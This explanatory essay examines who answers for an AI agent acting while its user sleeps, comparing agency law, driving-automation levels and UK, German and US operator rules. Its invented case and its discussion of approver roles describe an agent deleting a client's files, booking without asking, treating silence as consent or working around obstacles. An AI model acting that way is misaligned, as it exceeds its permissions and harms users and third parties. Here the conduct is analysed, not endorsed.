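# Who is responsible for an AI agent when its user is not watching

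## What does it mean for an agent to act while its user is away?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions towards a goal set by its user. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it, pay an invoice or reorganise a folder. Because an agent can work for hours without help, its user may be asleep or busy with something else while it acts, but someone must still answer for the result. Most of the available answers about who is responsible come from older fields: the law of agency, contract and tort, the rules for self-driving cars, and research on people who supervise machines.

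In an invented case, a small consultancy supplies its staff with an AI agent and connects it to the shared drive. At 11 p.m. a user asks the agent to book "a good hotel" for a trip the following week and to tidy the shared work files, then goes to sleep. Overnight, the agent books a room at three times the price the user usually pays and deletes a client's files. No hack or crash was involved. The user had set no price limit, and deleting files is one way to tidy them. The user learns what happened in the morning, after the hotel has confirmed the reservation and the client has lost its files.

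### Agents that already work unattended

Consumers could sign up for agents of this kind by the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched one called Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to Meta, Muse helps a person plan towards a goal and then "advances the work on its own", opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

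OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with agents called Dots. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. OpenAI originally pitched Dots as a way for ChatGPT to keep working after the user closed the app, as Keverenge (2026) recalls in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A Dot told to keep watching an internet bill could flag a price rise and look for a better deal.

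Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, describes Dots as able to work "without any supervision or assistance", which is true of only some tasks. American subscribers can complete purchases through a feature called Wallet, where the user has to approve them, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only after the user agrees. But Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, so Wallet may not be the only way a Dot could commit its user to something. OpenAI advertises both independence and user control in *Introducing dots*, under headings that include "Dots can work on their own" and "You're always in control".

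### Who could have watched, and what they could have stopped

An overseer is the person or body with a duty to watch an agent, stop it, or answer for it. In the overnight case, this could be the user, the deployer, or the developer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, here the consultancy. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent product. When somebody runs an agent for purely private purposes, there may be no separate deployer, and EU law excludes such use from its definition of a deployer.

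What a sleeping user can stop depends on choices made before bed. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page about outside accounts that people connect to the chatbot, describes four settings:

- Under "Always ask", ChatGPT requests permission even to read from an account.
- "Allow read actions" lets it look without asking but not change anything.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves minor changes automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
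- "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts for whatever the connected app supports.

OpenAI lists deleting a file and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review. On a product with settings like these, the agent could have deleted the client's files because the user had allowed every action, which would be a bad choice by the user. Or the user could have allowed only low-risk actions and the software misjudged the deletion as one of them, which would be a fault in the developer's product. The user couldn't tell which had happened from the empty folder alone.

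The deployer has more power than the user over some of this. OpenAI does not let members of an employer-managed workspace grant standing approval for every future action, and the employer's restrictions override any approval a member has given. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate administrator settings for who may use a connected app and when ChatGPT must ask before using it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* has a section on a compliance log platform, for reviewing past activity. A consultancy with such tools could have blocked deletions on the shared drive in advance and could probably reconstruct the night's events afterwards, but it is much less likely to have had anyone monitoring the agent at 3 a.m.

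Of the three, only the developer can plausibly claim to be watching at all hours. Each Dot gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, and Muse too runs on a dedicated virtual machine, which holds both the agent and the user's data. That arrangement should let the company halt an agent without touching the user's laptop. It is harder to say whether the company should also monitor what each agent does. Meta sells Muse partly on privacy, and that promise is hard to reconcile with supervising what customers use their agents for. The company also cannot tell from a hotel booking that the price is three times what this traveller usually pays, which the user would know.

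### Watching, acting and paying

Asking which of these parties is "responsible" combines several questions. One is who has a duty to monitor the agent and step in. Another is who legally counts as having done what the agent did. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for a rule that treats the act of a machine or person as the act of someone else. A third question is who pays for the harm.

These questions can have different answers, and in ordinary life they often do. When a courier carelessly dents a parked car, the courier had the duty to watch the road, but the employer will usually have to pay even if it did nothing wrong, under a rule called vicarious liability. When a shop assistant sells a coat, the sale is the shop's act even if the owner wasn't in the building. So the fact that the user in the overnight case was asleep, and therefore not watching, doesn't show that the user didn't book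 the room. The hotel cares about attribution, because that determines whether it has a contract and with whom. The client cares about payment. Someone's failure to watch may affect what the client can recover, but a user could owe the hotel for the room without having had a duty to stay awake.

Agency law lets one person, the agent, act on behalf of another, the principal. Both must consent to the arrangement, and the principal keeps the right to give instructions. When the agent acts within the authority the principal has granted, the agent's dealings bind the principal as if the principal had been there. For example, a merchant who sends a buyer to market must pay for what the buyer was authorized to order. An agent can sometimes bind the principal beyond that grant through apparent authority, which arises when the principal has led outsiders to believe that the agent had the authority.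 The agent owes the principal loyalty and care, must follow instructions, and may have to compensate the principal for disobeying them.

Agency law exists for principals who are somewhere else, and a sleeping user seems to be in a similar position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likened delegating to a Dot, the company's personal AI agent, to delegating to a chief of staff (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). But a chief of staff is a person, who can consent to the job, owe duties and pay damages, and software can't do any of these things. Law and computer science share the word "agent" partly by accident. Computer scientists use it much more loosely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) traces their usage to a standard textbook that defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts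 on it, which would include a thermostat. The name alone doesn't settle whether the user of an AI agent counts as a principal, or what follows for a contract the user never saw.

### When a driver may stop watching

Engineers have worked out the duty to watch in most detail for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in *J3016*, the current edition of which was published in 2021. The scale covers what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them in real time. The levels differ in how much of that task the system performs and in who must respond when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

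| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who is ready to drive | Set conditions |
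| 4, high | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a human driver could manage |

For an absent user, the important distinction is between Level 3 and Level 4 driving automation. At Level 3 the car does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then the person has to drive or bring the car to a safe stop. That person must also react to an evident breakdown elsewhere in the vehicle. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene", and someone in the driver's seat is a passenger while the Level 4 feature is engaged. In an example from SAE International, a car that suffers a failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help.

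*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says that a Level 3 user who ignores the prompt endangers people, while a Level 4 user who ignores one may only fail to reach the destination. SAE keeps a feature at Level 3 if it can pull over by itself only when there happens to be an empty shoulder, because it cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case. It would be sensible to be as strict with software, and not yet leave an agent alone overnight if it usually, but not always, pauses when it is unsure.

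### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues built a comparable scale for AI agents that defines each level by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without user involvement. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it check with the user before every step. Their running example is a research task, but the roles also apply to the hotel example.

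As an *operator*, the user plans and the agent helps on request, perhaps by suggesting search terms or summarising reviews. (In traffic law, "operator" instead means whoever the statute treats as driving.) A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over any part of it. With the user as *consultant*, the agent leads but asks about preferences, such as what "good" means and how much the user wants to spend. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. The agent would choose the hotel and ask for a yes or no before paying. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

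A user acting as an operator or a collaborator has to be awake, and a consultant can sleep only if the agent waits for answers. The overnight agent treated its user as an observer. Feng and colleagues write that the risks of this design may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it is most justified when a user's interventions would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. An agent working in a hotel's booking system or a client's folder meets neither condition. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build for internal use, has since adopted the scale's five roles and requires more rigorous controls at the higher levels.

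The level numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An approver is at level 4 of the agent scale but must answer when called, like the person at Level 3 in a car. The resemblance is loose, because a car on a motorway needs an answer within seconds, while most hotel bookings can wait until morning. An approver can therefore sleep through the night safely, provided that the agent waits when it gets no reply. If the agent treats silence as consent, or works around the obstacle, the approver has become an observer without choosing to. An observer resembles the Level 4 passenger but lacks the passenger's main protection, which is that SAE's Level 4 requires the system to reach a safe state by itself. Feng and colleagues describe an observer's agent as one that keeps trying until it gets past the obstacle or finds a way round it, and their definition does not require it to stop safely.

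The car scale also leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task, so its levels describe only how the car gets to where the human has chosen to go. A user who asks an agent for "a good hotel" leaves part of that choice to the agent. The agent could carry out every step of the booking correctly and still book a hotel the user didn't want, and a scale modelled on driving doesn't cover that kind of error.

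One product can put the same person in several of these roles. A Dot's user is close to an observer while the Dot monitors an internet bill, and an approver when the Dot seeks a refund. SAE faced the same difficulty and attached its levels to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the vehicle. For agents, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and that the developer renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. They would determine the level by giving the agent tasks with no user, then adding help step by step until it succeeds often enough. That would measure how much help an agent needs to finish, but not whether it asks when it should. The overnight agent might do well on this test because it finished both its jobs, unless the examiners also checked the price and counted the client's files.

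Both scales describe what a design requires of people, which may not be what people do. The abstract of the driving standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), describes a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person "still has the role of driver" but is neglecting it. By the same reasoning, a user to whom the developer gave the role of approver keeps that role while asleep. Whether the law should blame such a user is a separate question, which SAE International leaves open by calling its levels "technical rather than legal". A legislature could agree that the passenger in a Level 4 car is not driving and still give that passenger a legal duty.

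## Whom does traffic law treat as the driver when nobody is driving?

Traffic codes assume that a moving car has a driver. The driver needs a licence, gets the ticket for running a red light, and has to stop and help after a crash. When software does the driving, a legislature must either give these duties to someone else or drop them. It usually starts by defining the car's "operator", who need not touch the wheel. American states have variously defined the operator as the person who switches the system on, the system's owner, or the system itself. Britain and Germany have instead created a new role for someone who oversees a driverless car.

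### The person who switches the system on

A California rule from 2012 defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The rule is section 38750(a)(4) of the state's Vehicle Code, which appears in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024). Someone asleep in the driver's seat is therefore the operator, and so is someone at home who sends an empty car to collect a parcel.

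Florida passed a similar rule in the same year but disregarded where anyone sat. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), a person became the operator by engaging the technology, "regardless of whether the person is physically present in the vehicle". This answer is the hardest of all on an absent user. It is attractive because it identifies one person who made a decision and who can't escape responsibility by getting out of the car.

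The rule works less well for robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, because a passenger who taps a button to begin the trip has, in a sense, switched the system on. Under *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a passenger may summon a car and enter a destination but "does not engage the technology". That seems to leave the company running the fleet as the operator, since a "person" in the Vehicle Code can be a corporation. A discussion draft of the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* would have limited the operator to a "natural person", so police might have had to find the individual employee who had started the car.

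### Why Florida and Texas changed their answer

Florida's old section allowed a person with a valid driving licence to operate an autonomous vehicle, so each trip needed a licensed human to start it. In 2019 the legislature dropped that requirement for fully autonomous cars and made the software the operator. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the automated driving system, when engaged, "shall be deemed to be the operator". The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019) said the revisions would let cars drive themselves "with or without a licensed human occupant, or any occupant". Six months earlier, the US Department of Transportation had advised states to review traffic laws that might hinder automated vehicles.

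The same bill dealt with duties that only a person can perform. Florida drivers must give their details and help the injured after a crash, and they may not leave a car unattended without stopping the engine and removing the key. The bill exempted fully autonomous cars from the rule on unattended cars, and from the crash duties if the owner promptly reports the crash or the car can alert the police itself.

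In 2017, Texas made the owner of an automated driving system the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic law, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, the engaged system itself is the operator instead, "including for purposes of assessing compliance" with those laws. The change from "solely" to "including" means that the software may also be the operator for other purposes, which the legislature did not list.

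The reasons for the Texas change are harder to trace. The bill's official statement of purpose is about trucking companies, which feared that requiring safety equipment and coaching drivers might make their independent contractors count as employees. It calls the bill "narrow, targeted legislation" and gives no reason for redefining the operator.

The old wording was ambiguous, which may explain the change. Someone who buys a self-driving car owns the car but may have only a licence to use its software, so the system's "owner" could have been the buyer or the developer. The 2017 act borrowed its definition of an owner from vehicle registration rules, which were not written for software. The 2025 act also created a state authorisation for companies that run driverless cars commercially, which gave Texas a list of businesses to hold to account.

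### A ticket for software

Software has no money, can't appear in court and has no licence to lose. If a statute only called it the operator, nobody would have to pay the ticket. Texas addresses this in the next subsection, which directs any citation to the vehicle's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the authorisation holder. So when a robotaxi runs a red light, a company pays, much as it would if the law called the company the operator.

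When the law treats the software as the operator, a person in the back seat needs no driving licence. Texas lawmakers placed the duties that follow a collision on "the automated motor vehicle", a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver. The car can perform these duties only if somebody has built it to do so or stands ready to act for it.

Texas's operator rule covers any engaged system from Level 3 upwards, but its citation rule covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. For a Level 3 car, whose user must be ready to take over, Texas made the software the operator but did not say in that section who would receive the ticket.

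Florida was less specific about who is responsible. Its Senate staff wrote that the 2019 bill put responsibility on the driving system, "potentially including the owner, manufacturer, or seller of the system". That gives an injured person three possible defendants without saying which is responsible first. Florida does require insurance for driverless cars on ride-hailing networks, so a passenger hurt in a robotaxi should have an insurer to claim against, whoever the operator is. Calling software the operator is a reasonable way to release the person in the back seat from a driver's duties, but a poor way to identify who is responsible for the driving, and Texas needed a separate rule for that.

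### Two operators in Texas

Texas officials have not kept to the new definition. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (May 2026), defines the operator as "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". This is close to California's rule but contradicts the Texas statute, so a police officer using both documents would find two different operators for the same car.

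A handout cannot amend a statute, so the ticket should still go to the owner or authorisation holder. But the statute uses "operator" in two ways. It makes the software the operator, yet it also bars any "person" from operating a driverless car commercially without authorisation. Breaking that rule is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. Software cannot apply for an authorisation or be a defendant, so the operator in this part of the law must be a human or a company. TxDMV likewise describes the operator as generally the party responsible for meeting the authorisation requirements. The most workable reading is that the software is the operator under the rules of the road, while the company is the operator for authorisation purposes.

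Individually owned vehicles in personal use need no authorisation under the permit scheme, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. According to the police handout, personal use is exempt from all the requirements and enforcement processes of S.B. 2807, although nothing in the act's operator and citation rules limits them to commercial cars. On the statute's wording, a private owner asleep in a Level 4 car in Texas would still get the ticket, even though the owner is not the operator.

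The authorisation gives the state only moderate control over companies. TxDMV may move to restrict or suspend an authorisation on safety grounds only when a car's driving has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must first give the company time to fix the problem. If the company asks for a hearing and the state doesn't hold it in time, the authorisation is automatically reinstated. A car in personal use has no authorisation to suspend.

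### Somebody on duty in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates cars that have a user-in-charge, a person in the car who could take control, from those that do not. A journey without one needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, such as a car that has stopped in a live lane. The operator doesn't have to drive the car remotely. The authorised self-driving entity, which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. The Act requires this entity to be of good repute and good financial standing, which addresses the problem that software can't pay. One company may be both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity.

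Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require a technical supervisor for cars that drive without a driver. People sometimes describe this supervisor as a company, but the law requires a natural person. The supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside the car. The duties begin when the car sends a signal:

- If the car proposes an unusual manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to get round an obstruction, the supervisor assesses the proposal and may approve it.
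- If the car signals that the driving function should be off, the supervisor must switch it off at once.
- The supervisor evaluates the car's reports about its own condition and takes any steps that safety requires.
- If the car has brought itself to a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take whatever steps road safety requires.

The supervisor need not watch the road continuously. In Feng and colleagues' terms for AI agents, the supervisor is an approver, who answers when called. The car's keeper, who runs it and bears its costs, must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. A company that keeps a car can therefore be responsible for providing a supervisor without being one. In both countries, the passenger can sleep because the duty to respond belongs to someone who took on the role before the journey began.

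### California's notices of noncompliance

California's definition of an operator did not help police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, when they stopped an empty Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. They had no driver to ticket. Shortly before the rules changed, the Miami Herald (2026) wrote that driverless cars had "gotten away with it".

The change came from Assembly Bill 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024 after public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns. A draft from May of that year would have sent an ordinary traffic citation to the manufacturer whenever the technology was engaged, even with somebody in the driver's seat. The final law created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure, which took effect on 1 July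 2026. An officer who sees a violation leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review because the driving seemed to put someone at risk.

The notice must include the licence plate, the alleged violation, the time and place, and confirmation that the technology was engaged, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can then request video and driving data. The DMV's memo to the industry does not attach a fine to the notice, but a manufacturer that fails to forward one may lose its permit. The notice is more like a complaint to a regulator than a speeding ticket. That suits a fleet better than a human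 driver, because when one car makes a mistake, every car with the same software may be prone to it.

Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. After cars run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the DMV negotiated with the company, which voluntarily halved its fleet. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Under the new regulations the DMV can also reduce a fleet, restrict where and when it runs, or require a person on board.

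Assembly Bill 1777 also requires the company to have a remote human operator whom emergency workers can reach within 30 seconds and who can immobilise the car. If officials order cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

A public count of the notices issued since July is hard to find. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a Waymo car that seemed to try to pass highway patrol cars in November but does not report a notice. Parking tickets are easier to count because they are issued to the car and need no driver. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. Fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8300 parking tickets* (2026), or about $115 a ticket. Waymo was adding cars throughout this period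 and says it is working to improve its parking, but a large company can treat fines of this size as a running cost.

Losing access to roads is a more serious penalty. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban came after the cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). California is also adding fines for particular conduct. Under a new rule, a company will pay if its car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

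### The overnight agent under each rule

In the invented case from the previous section, a consultancy's AI agent booked an expensive hotel and deleted a client's files while its user slept. The traffic rules would lead to different answers about who was responsible.

| Rule | Where it applies | Who would answer for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever engages the system | California; Florida until 2019 | The user, asleep or not |
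| Owner of the system | Texas, 2017 to 2025 | Probably the developer, if the consultancy only subscribes |
| The system, with the citation sent to a named party | Texas since 2025 | The consultancy, if it counts as owner or holds the authorisation |
| The system, with no single payer | Florida since 2019 | The agent in name; the consultancy, developer or seller in practice |
| Licensed company | Britain | A firm licensed to oversee the agent |
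| Supervisor on call | Germany | A person whom the consultancy must provide |

The first answer is uncertain because the user might resemble either an owner who sends out a private car or a robotaxi passenger who enters a destination, and California treats the two differently. A user who connected the accounts and chose the permissions has done much more than a passenger. But the consultancy, not the overnight user, had connected the shared drive. It would be fair to treat this user as a passenger for the deleted files, and perhaps as the operator for the hotel booking if the user had supplied the payment card.

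Most of these rules settle who is to blame after the fact. Only the British and German roles, and California's staffed emergency line, would have put a person in a position to intervene at 3 a.m. Even the German supervisor might have missed the deletion, because an agent that mistakes deleting files for tidying has no reason to send a signal.

All these rules rely on things that cars have and AI agents mostly lack, such as number plates, required insurance and permits. A police officer can identify a car by its number plate without knowing who owns it, while a hotel that receives a booking from an AI agent may see only the guest's name and payment card. California requires manufacturers to show $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance, and Texas requires insurance, registration and a recording device. In California, an ordinary-sized car must also complete 50,000 test miles with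 a driver before its maker can get a driverless permit. A developer needs no comparable permit to release an AI agent that books hotels, and a consultancy can connect that agent to a client's files the same day.

A regulator can also restrict where a car drives. The DMV could bar Waymo from freeways but still allow it on city streets. An agent with broad permissions, however, can move from a hotel website to a shared drive without crossing any boundary that a public authority controls. Traffic police also enforce public rules, and an officer can see a car run a red light. There are no such rules for tidying a folder, and it isn't illegal to make an expensive booking.

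The analogy between self-driving cars and AI agents is weakest on the choice of what to do. California, Florida and Texas all follow the engineers' standard, which leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task. Their operator rules therefore don't help decide who is responsible when a car drives well but goes to the wrong airport, or when an agent books the wrong hotel.

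## What must a person who may look away still do?

Britain's licensed operators look after cars that can complete a journey with nobody at the controls, but many self-driving features will handle only part of a journey. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* gives the example of a "motorway chauffeur system", which drives on the motorway and leaves the rest to a human. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat can't go to sleep as a robotaxi passenger can. In sections 46 to 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Parliament calls this person the user-in-charge and sets out which of a driver's duties they still have.

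### Awake, in the seat and free to look away

Under section 46, a user-in-charge is someone in an authorised car who could take control but isn't controlling it, while a self-driving feature that needs such a person is on, so someone who sends a car out from home cannot be one. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on putting the Act into practice, adds that a user-in-charge must be awake, sober and licensed to drive. They may take their eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, which switches off if they need to take over, but they may not use a mobile phone.

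The role comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), published after a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain. They recommended that the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody monitors the road, the car or the way it drives. The car could still ask a person to take over. The Commissions called readiness for such a request "receptivity" and distinguished it from monitoring with an example from SAE International: people notice a ringing telephone without watching it.

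At Level 3, SAE also expects the user to react to an evident breakdown. The Law Commissions thought it "unrealistic to expect" someone who isn't paying attention to the road to deal with a burst tyre. They also pointed out that a person listening to loud music may not hear an ambulance. In their scheme, the car has to detect when it can't handle something and request help.

### Whose act is it when the car runs a red light?

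Section 47 protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, a regulator takes the matter up with the company responsible for its driving. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act justify the immunity partly on the grounds that many traffic offences are "strict liability", meaning that a driver can be guilty without having been careless. Without the immunity, courts could convict a user-in-charge of speeding even if they had been lawfully reading while the car was controlling its speed.

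The protection can continue after the person takes over. In an example from the Law Commissions, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and then hands back control. The person is now driving in the wrong direction. That is an offence, but they have a defence if a careful and competent driver could not have avoided committing it.

Section 49 makes the user-in-charge the driver for the purposes of every other law, so that drivers' duties still apply when the car is driving itself. Section 49(2) limits this so that it doesn't undo section 47. Traffic laws apply to the user-in-charge as they would to a driver who did what that person actually did. A court may not treat the car's behaviour as something the user brought about "when it is not in fact so brought about".

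Suppose a user-in-charge is holding a phone when the car crosses a solid white line. The user can be prosecuted for using a phone at the wheel, but the law does not treat the user as having crossed the line. Section 49(2) therefore rules out the kind of attribution that agency law uses to bind a principal. Parliament could have attributed the car's driving to the person who switched it on, as California does, but chose not to.

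### When the car asks for help

A car issues a transition demand when its user-in-charge needs to take over, which starts a countdown called the transition period. The Act requires the government to set conditions for these demands. As far as is reasonably practicable, anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge, including a deaf driver, must be able to perceive the demand. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. The car must then give another signal that the period has ended, and deal safely with a person who has not responded.

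Under section 48, the immunity ends with the transition period, whether or not the person has touched the wheel. Ignoring the demand was not meant to be an offence in itself. The Law Commissions explained that if the car parks safely at the roadside, nobody has broken the law. But if it stops in a live motorway lane, the user could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and possibly of careless or dangerous driving.

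A substantial minority of those the Law Commissions consulted wanted a stricter rule, under which a car would count as self-driving only if it could always get itself out of the traffic. The commissions thought this unrealistic, partly because some motorways have no hard shoulder. They instead set the minimum as a controlled stop in lane with hazard lights flashing. A sleeping or distracted user could therefore be legally liable for the consequences of a stop that the car made as designed. However, section 48 restores the user's immunity if the offence results from the car breaching its requirements for handling an unanswered demand.

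It is a little unclear how this fits with section 49(2). If a court may not treat the car's behaviour as the user's, it is odd to hold the user liable for where the car stopped. The commissions avoided the problem by treating the self-driving feature as switched off when the transition period ends, which makes the person an ordinary driver. Under the Act, each car's authorisation specifies when a feature counts as engaged, so the answer could depend on how officials write those documents.

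Nobody has settled how long the countdown should be. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, which the Department for Transport calls a de facto international benchmark. The Act doesn't specify a minimum, and a newer draft UN regulation leaves manufacturers to justify their own. The Law Commissions found that some reviews of the research had judged ten seconds adequate, but that there was no single accepted figure. The time needed depends on the traffic, the light and how absorbed the user is in a film or book. Some people the Commissions consulted doubted that a handover in a moving vehicle could ever be safe without much more warning.

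The government's 2025 call for evidence asked whether to set a minimum period for handovers, how long it should be, and whether it should vary with the situation or the user. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, leaves handovers to the wider regulatory framework. By late July 2026 ministers had not published a response to the call for evidence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

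### The duties that remain

The user-in-charge keeps a driver's duties that don't involve driving. Most appear in the Law Commissions' summary of their report.

| Duty | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Insure the car and check that any load is secure | Before setting off |
| Stay awake, sober and in the driving seat | Whenever the self-driving feature is on |
| Make sure that children wear seat belts | During the journey |
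| Take over driving | Before the transition period ends |
| Pay tolls and congestion charges | When the route incurs them |
| Leave the car legally parked | On getting out |
| Exchange insurance details and report to the police | After an accident |

Section 48 removes the user's immunity for tolls and parking, even though the car may have chosen the route and the parking space. For parking, the user loses immunity only by voluntarily leaving the car where it has stopped. The parking rule is fair because someone getting out can look for a yellow line. The toll rule is harder to justify, since the user has to find out whether the route includes any tolls, and a car could easily be built to warn of them.

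A user-in-charge also loses the immunity if tampering with the car's equipment lets the self-driving feature run somewhere it isn't authorised to, and the user either did the tampering deliberately or knew that somebody else had. An honest mistake about where the feature may be used does not remove the immunity.

Climbing into the back seat doesn't end the role's duties either. Under section 49(3), the person still counts as the driver until somebody else takes over or the feature disengages. Section 53 also makes it an offence to use a car with nobody in a position to control it, unless a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The offence is more serious if the car kills or badly injures someone. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the offence is meant to ensure that a human or a company is always responsible for the vehicle.

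### Who has to prove what

Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime, but section 51 puts some of the burden on the person who claims the immunity. A defendant must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. If they say instead that the car mishandled an unanswered demand, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

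Someone who was looking at a screen will struggle to prove any of this from memory and will need the car's records, which the manufacturer may hold. The Law Commissions recommended that cars record when self-driving starts and stops, and that companies give users access to data for civil claims. The user of an AI agent would have similar trouble showing which deletions the agent made by itself.

A user keeps the immunity if they rely on a car's authorisation and have no reason to know that the government has withdrawn it. This sensibly protects inattentive people, because it doesn't require them to follow regulatory news.

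The role is not yet in force. Most of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts on dates that ministers choose, and the parts they brought into force in January and May 2026 did not include sections 46 to 51. The January changes extended an existing offence of tampering with vehicles to cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the May changes concerned permits for passenger services. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

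### Treating the computer as a driver

Two American researchers, the law professor William Widen and the autonomous vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman, would protect the inattentive user through the civil law of negligence. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that state legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". A court would find the computer driver negligent if the car drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay.

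The main alternative is product liability, under which an injured person generally has to show that the car was defective. For driving software, this could mean hiring experts to argue about code and design. Under the computer driver rule, a cyclist could simply show that the car ran a red light and that a careful driver would have stopped. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) proposes keeping product liability in its usual role, but not as the only remedy for everyday crashes.

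There is also a constitutional reason for calling the software a driver. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If the software were classified as equipment, the states could lose control over who is liable for bad driving. Classifying it as a driver leaves that control with the states.

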